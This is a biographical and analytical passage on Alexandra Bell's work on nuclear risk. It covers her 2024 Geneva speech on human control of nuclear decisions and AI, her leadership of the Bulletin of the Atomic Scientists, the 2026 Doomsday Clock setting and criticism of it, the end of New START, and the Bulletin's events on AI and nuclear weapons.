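On 25 July 2024, Bell spoke at an event that the European Leadership Network and the German foreign ministry held alongside the NPT meeting in Geneva. The event was about a new report with a checklist for governments considering new technologies for nuclear decision-making. Her short speech, which the State Department published as *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (2024), is her fullest statement as an official about AI and nuclear weapons.

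She began with the benefits, saying that AI could give leaders better information and might open up new ways to verify arms control agreements. She then named miscalculation and escalation as dangers but did not describe how AI might cause either.

Her main point was about human control, the commitment that people, not automated systems, make the decisions about using nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had put this in writing two years earlier in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for the NPT review conference. They promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Bell called this a "clear red line" for AI and automation, and said the United States had encouraged China and Russia to make the same commitment.

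She then went through four proposals that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had made to the five governments in June 2023:

- crisis communication channels among the five capitals
- a system in which all five announce their missile launches to each other
- openness about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets
- a human in the loop in nuclear command and control, which covers the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning, decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons

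The first two look a lot like what Bell, Baklitskiy and Zhao had recommended in October 2020, but nothing connects their article to Sullivan's speech, and such ideas were common in the field.

"Unfortunately, consensus has not been reached," she said, promising that the United States would keep trying. She did not say which government had objected to what, but she hinted at it by wishing that Russia and China would take "a similarly constructive approach". She also said that the conduct of the three Western powers stood in "striking contrast" to theirs. In 2020 she had put her name to the advice that governments should talk to each other rather than about each other. In Geneva she did some of both, as government speakers at NPT meetings usually do.

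With the five making no progress, Bell turned to steps a country could take alone, citing the Failsafe review as an example. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to commission an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and related systems, including those that warn of an attack. The study was meant to find weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of a weapon. Existing safeguards against such use include coded locks that someone must release before a weapon will work and the rule that no one person can launch or detonate one, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

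The model was a commission led by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, which produced more than 50 such steps in 1992. In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Andreasen (2024), a former White House arms control official, argued that every nuclear-armed state should carry out such reviews because they need no treaty, verification or agreement with an adversary. This gives the reviews an advantage over the four proposals, but other countries cannot check what a review found or whether anyone acted on it.

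Before the results were due, Bell called the review a "landmark study" and said its findings would shape investment and policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had lobbied for the review, says it ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. This is too little information to show whether the review deserved her praise.

### What the promise of human control covers

The three governments made their 2022 political promise in a working paper, which has no legal force, and set up no means of checking it. They described it as "consistent with long-standing policy", so none of them was agreeing to change anything. Bell reads the promise as a limit on AI, which is a natural interpretation, but the paper never mentions AI.

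A machine that could order a launch by itself would break the promise. The case of software that only informs people's decisions is much less clear. Suppose that software sorts the signals from a country's satellites and reports incoming missiles. An officer passes the warning on, advisers lay out the options and the president orders retaliation. People make each decision, but if the software is wrong and nobody has time to find out, human control does not prevent the mistake.

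The word "informing" suggests that the three governments had this earlier stage in mind too. But they did not define "critical" or say how much involvement is enough. An officer who confirms the alert after a glance at a screen is arguably involved.

Early warning and decision support are also where AI is likely to be used first, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. AI could help there. An American president might have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate, as Bell's old employer, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, points out, and better detection could stop a false alarm from going further. But the Center also notes that machine-learning systems need large amounts of accurate training data, and very little exists from real nuclear conflicts. So the first benefit on Bell's list, better information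 for leaders, comes from the uses of AI that the commitment regulates least.

Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, gives the most thorough criticism in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He supports the principle but thinks launch authority is the easy part, because the danger is well understood and relatively simple to prohibit. He worries more about systems outside nuclear command and control, such as intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and language models that help write assessments. Their output can reach a president without anyone knowing that AI shaped it. People under stress also tend to trust machines too much, and an error in one system can spread through others. He wants governments to trace these routes and tell leaders what part AI played in the advice they receive.

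In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command and control. By 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative was writing that AI was being integrated into nuclear systems.

He also found that the first draft of the State Department's declaration on the military use of AI contained the sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. The final version, which 54 countries had endorsed by April 2024, does not mention nuclear weapons. The United States was thus urging Russia and China to accept a commitment that it had dropped from its main international text on military AI. The 2022 promise still stood, and the omission may have made the declaration easier for other countries to sign, but it can't have helped the US case to Russia and China.

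On 16 November 2024, a few months after Bell's speech, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no sign that Bell had a part in the agreement, but it gave the United States some of what she had asked for in Geneva from China, the government that had been hardest to engage. The agreement was not binding. As Shanahan describes it, it concerned authorising and carrying out a launch, which is narrower than the 2022 wording about informing the decision.

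Russia was not a party to it. The five met in Dubai on 4 December, with China as chair. China's announcement of the meeting described a "candid discussion on nuclear doctrines" and did not mention AI or human control.

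## President and CEO of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, since 2025

In May 2024 Rachel Bronson, who had led the Bulletin for nearly ten years, said that she would step down at the end of the year, according to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists newsletter (2024). The Bulletin named Bell president and chief executive on 3 February 2025. She took over the same day, according to the Hendersonville Lightning's *New keeper of atomic Doomsday Clock is an EHHS grad from Tuxedo*. Bronson stayed on as a senior adviser, according to Salon's *Rachel Bronson*.

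The week before Bell took over, the Bulletin announced that the Doomsday Clock stood at 89 seconds to midnight. She said in the *New York Times* interview reposted on Portside that it had stood at five minutes when she entered the field.

### Who runs the Bulletin and who sets the Clock

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped build the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin in 1945. The Doomsday Clock first appeared on the cover of its magazine in 1947. The Bulletin is mainly a media organisation, with a free website and a magazine that comes out six times a year. More than half of the website's visitors are outside the United States, and half are under 35. The Bulletin covers AI under disruptive technologies, a category that John Mecklin, the Bulletin's longtime editor-in-chief, described as a "grab bag" in Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe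 is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026).

When Bronson was appointed, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) made her responsible for publishing, events and public communications, including announcements about the Doomsday Clock. Bell's duties seem much the same. Her Women's Media Center biography also lists "management of the Doomsday Clock", which could mislead readers because she does not decide the Clock's time.

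The Science and Security Board, a panel of about 18 experts, sets the Doomsday Clock each January after consulting the Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates. Its members also advise the editorial staff and speak for the Bulletin in the press, in coordination with the chief executive, according to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board*. Jerry Brown, a former governor of California, joined as executive chair some years before Bell arrived. The Bulletin announced at the time that he would work alongside three board chairs.

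Bell also takes part in some editorial decisions. *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026) states that the editor-in-chief would choose the biosecurity and AI fellows in consultation with her and the editorial staff. Mecklin retired that year after 15 years at the Bulletin, and Sharon Weinberger succeeded him (*What's new at the Bulletin*).

### From 89 seconds to 85

On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock to 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been to midnight. Bell moved the minute hand at the ceremony. In the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board blamed a "failure of leadership" and gave reasons in each of its fields:

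- **Nuclear weapons:** Three conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate: Russia's war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June. New START was about to expire, and the United States was planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system with interceptors in space.
- **Climate:** Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had reached 150 percent of its preindustrial level, and the Trump administration was working against renewable energy.
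- **Biology:** Scientists had warned about "mirror life", synthetic cells built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade the normal controls on their growth and spread. Governments had no plan for preventing it.
- **AI:** The United States, Russia and China were building AI into their armed forces. AI might also help people to design new pathogens and spread disinformation, and Trump had revoked an earlier order on AI safety.

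The board added that nationalistic autocracy was making all these threats harder to deal with. It did not divide the four seconds among them, so there is no way to tell how much AI contributed.

Bell had called human control a red line in Geneva. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the board's longer account of AI, goes further. The head of US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, had said that a human would always make the final decision but that AI might conceivably be used in the systems that support that decision. The board replied that relying too heavily on "black-box systems", whose workings people cannot inspect, could be a serious danger even with a human in the loop. It asked the three governments to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control.

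Bell said at the announcement that the Clock "does not predict the future" but "illuminates our current reality," as Levy (2026) reported in *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*. She also pointed out that it had moved back before. It stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, after the Cold War, and went from five minutes to six as recently as 2010. In the Bulletin's press release, *Doomsday Clock Moves Closer to Midnight as Global Existential Threats Worsen* (2026), she called change "both necessary and possible" and said that people had to demand it from their leaders.

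### Criticism of the Clock

In The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026), the sociologist Anne Hendershott argued that the board is judging politics and treats almost anything the United States does as dangerous. Her main example was the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. She said US intelligence assessments had found that the strikes set the programme back by up to two years, and argued that a neutral measure of nuclear danger should therefore have moved away from midnight.

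The board had considered this, writing that the strikes might have constrained Iran or might have persuaded it to pursue a weapon in secret, and that nobody yet knew which. That doubt is reasonable, and Iran was only one of many issues the board considered. Hendershott also cited a complaint by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the Clock moved in 2020 partly over North Korea but made no comparable move in 2016, when North Korea tested two bombs under Obama. Two settings are weak evidence of bias, because the board weighs so many other factors each year. She has a better case about tone. A phrase like "President Trump's war on renewable energy" sounds like campaign rhetoric, and people who voted for him will probably stop reading there.

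Mecklin responded to a milder criticism, that the Clock is a gimmick. He told Salon that it is a metaphor and "not a scientific calculation", but that it represents the judgment of leading experts and reaches at least tens of millions of people, and he asked what else did that. Bell made the same argument in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), where she doubted that a plain statement from a group of scientists would reach as many people.

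They are probably right about the audience, but a large audience doesn't show that the board judged the risks correctly. Since there is no formula, outsiders can disagree with the clock's setting but have no way to check it. Mecklin's candour about this is welcome, though a figure as precise as "85 seconds" tends to suggest a calculation.

Joseph Cirincione, a retired president of the Ploughshares Fund, where Bell once worked, had a different worry. He told 404 Media that he thought the Clock was accurate and worth keeping, but that so close to midnight "the metric loses its power". The latest move cut the remaining time by less than 5 percent, and if the board wants to keep issuing warnings, its moves will have to stay about that small. Asked how low the Clock could go before the metaphor broke down, Bell said she hoped never to find out and added, "We go until midnight", which does not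 really solve the problem Cirincione raised.

(Cirincione also wanted the board to talk about Trump's mental fitness, and predicted that it would avoid the subject so as to seem nonpartisan. It did avoid it, although its members mentioned Trump many times. Hendershott would presumably not have counted this as restraint.)

### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, nine days after the Clock announcement. In September 2025, Putin had suggested that Russia and the United States keep observing the treaty's main limits. The day before it expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio explained why Trump would not keep limits with Russia alone, saying that arms control now had to include China "because of their vast and rapidly growing stockpile".

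The administration had made the same demand in 2020, and the objections had changed little since. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wrote that there was no sign Trump's team had proposed any arms control talks to China since returning to office. In *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, Kimball (2026) called for separate talks with Beijing and a freeze on the number of launchers held by each of the five nuclear-weapon states. By his figures, the United States and Russia each had fewer than 800 strategic launchers, China had about 550, and France and Britain had about 100 between them.

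Those figures partly support the administration's position. In 2019 Bell had argued that China's arsenal, counted in warheads, was about a twentieth the size of the American or Russian one. Launchers can be empty, but it is harder to put off dealing with a country that has more than two thirds as many of them as the United States. The figures don't justify giving up the limits on Russia in the meantime. Doing so did not constrain China, and Kimball expected that any American build-up would encourage China to speed up its own.

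Bell was somewhat hopeful about Trump when she started the job. Talking to the *New York Times* the week before the Bulletin named her, she welcomed his comments at Davos about reducing nuclear threats but criticised his withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. By December 2025 she was writing in the Bulletin that his new National Security Strategy justified isolationism and almost entirely ignored existential risks, according to a newsletter summary of her article (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). With New START about to lapse, she said that "nothing in 2025 trended in the right direction" on nuclear risk (Country & Town House, *85 Seconds To Midnight*) and that long-standing diplomatic frameworks were under duress or collapsing.

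Mecklin was blunter in June, saying there were "no constraints" any more. He thought the two governments could still agree to stay within the old limits without negotiating a new treaty.

### Why Bell puts nuclear war first

Bell told Ploughshares that she personally considers nuclear war the most dangerous threat because of "the speed and scope of devastation". She told the *New York Times* that a long-range missile can reach anywhere in the world in about 33 minutes. She called climate change, by contrast, a longer-term problem, and said that nothing else matters if governments get the nuclear problem wrong.

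Bell thinks the Bulletin should keep covering subjects other than nuclear weapons because, in her view, they make nuclear war more likely. Climate change could drive mass migration and raise tension between countries, which would be more dangerous if more of those countries had nuclear weapons. She also suggested that melting permafrost might release old pathogens, causing pandemics that might lead to conflict. Nuclear power could help with the climate, but a civil programme can also serve as a "nuclear weapon starter kit".

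The link through migration is easier to believe than the one through permafrost, which depends on several uncertain steps. Together, the links give nuclear experts a good reason to talk to climate scientists and biologists, as Bell wants. They are less useful to a government deciding where to spend its money, because she has not said how much any of them adds to the risk.

Bell has spoken only briefly about AI. She told Ploughshares that its arrival changed the security environment and that people could use it "both for good and bad". She struck much the same balance in her Geneva speech. She also wants AI experts involved in nuclear policy, because she doubts nuclear specialists can find the solutions alone.

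### The appeal to the public

Bell comes back to public pressure in nearly every interview. She told the *New York Times* that the conversation about existential risk had become too exclusive, and that people in places like her small home town, which Hurricane Helene had battered, should be as much a part of it as people in Washington.

She made the case at more length in October 2025 in *The threat of nuclear war never went away*, a *Los Angeles Times* article written with Jerry Brown. They used Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite*, about a nuclear attack on the United States, to reach readers who don't follow nuclear policy. They thought the film might be too optimistic about how well American missile defences work. Golden Dome needed a proper scientific review, they wrote, and even a reliable defence would not be enough, because an adversary could build more missiles or ones that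 evade it. They favoured "fearless diplomacy" backed by monitoring, which they credited with cutting the world's stockpile from nearly 70,000 weapons to about 13,000.

They also called for an honest debate about deterrence, arguing that it was reckless to keep threatening nuclear attack indefinitely and assume that nothing would go wrong. This is a fair challenge, but diplomacy is not an alternative to deterrence in the short run. Bell had spent years defending treaties that left both sides with large arsenals, and in 2019 she had worried that Trump was weakening the American promise to defend allies.

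Brown and Bell then claimed that public engagement had stimulated "every serious reduction in nuclear threats to date", citing the mothers who opposed atmospheric nuclear testing and the millions who marched for a freeze on weapons production. "Every" is too strong. Mecklin told Salon that in 1991 and 1992 the American and Russian leaders got rid of thousands of weapons simply by agreeing to. The freeze movement of the previous decade may have made that easier, but the leaders were not responding to street protests.

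Truthout cites a YouGov survey in which 69 percent of Americans said that nuclear weapons make the world more dangerous, and 49 percent approved of cutting the US arsenal. Many people therefore already agree with Bell, but they seldom raise the subject with politicians. She seems aware of this, since she told Ploughshares that politicians will not act unless they hear from constituents.

In *Eighty years and 89 seconds: It's time to fight against midnight*, her December 2025 essay for the Bulletin's 80th anniversary, Bell argued that every nuclear challenge was "trending in the wrong direction" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). The following month she told 404 Media that traffic to the website was up. Mecklin estimated that the Bulletin's reach had grown 15- or 20-fold since 2014, but he still thought that the few nuclear bills introduced in Congress each year had no chance of passing.

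### AI and the Nobel laureates

The Bulletin covered AI before Bell arrived and has covered it often since. In 2025 it began a year-long reporting series called "The AI Power Trip". At its annual event that November, Bell and Mecklin held conversations with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). In the anniversary issue, Héloïse Fayet wrote about how more data can bring more noise and deception into a nuclear crisis, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in a separate article that the world needed independent voices on AI and that the Bulletin could be one.

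On 19 February 2026 Bell was one of four listed speakers at an online event about AI in nuclear command and control, which the Bulletin ran with the Outrider Foundation. The Bulletin's announcement, *Decision Time* (2026), included the question of how anyone could build confidence in machine learning inside systems that have long relied on human judgment. The other speakers were Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, Leah Walker of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, and the Mexican diplomat Eduardo Sánchez Kiesslich. Sánchez Kiesslich had worked on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which Mexico, a country without nuclear weapons, led and the UN General Assembly adopted in 2025. Bell had spent her last years in government trying to get five nuclear powers to agree on the same subject.

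Bell's role differed between the two meetings of Nobel laureates. The first, in Chicago in July 2025, was about preventing nuclear war, and 129 laureates signed its declaration. Bell wrote in *A Thanksgiving message from the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* (2025) that the Bulletin was a partner in organising the meeting, and Truthout called her one of the chief organisers.

The second took place in Rome and at the Vatican in July 2026, and also covered AI. On 16 July more than a dozen laureates signed the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons. According to *AI for peace*, Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin's (2026) report on the meeting for the Bulletin, the participants warned that combining AI and nuclear weapons was quickly eroding human control, and urged governments to halt both arms races. It is unclear whether the Bulletin or Bell also helped to organise the meeting.

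Jill Hruby, a nuclear specialist whom Bell compared to "a number one draft pick", joined the Science and Security Board in July 2025 (*Jill Hruby joins the Science and Security Board*, 2025). Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin followed in 2026 (*Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board*). Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber security and AI, had already served on the board from 2016 to 2025. Bell said his knowledge mattered even more now that nuclear and AI risks "continue to intertwine".

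Lewis studies nuclear weapons in Asia and is known for analysing open sources such as satellite images. He also serves on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the AI company's models for dangerous abilities. This gives the board a member with inside knowledge of advanced AI, but it also means that someone who works with an AI company helps judge how dangerous AI is. He is one of many members, and the Bulletin disclosed the role when it announced his appointment. The Bulletin did not explain in the announcement how the board handles such conflicts, but an organisation that wants to be an independent voice on AI should do so.

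In October 2026 the Bulletin published *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, by Lin and the psychologist Paul Slovic. Slovic and Lin (2026) worried that current AI systems could help start such a war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and burying leaders in information during a crisis, even with a president still making the final decision.
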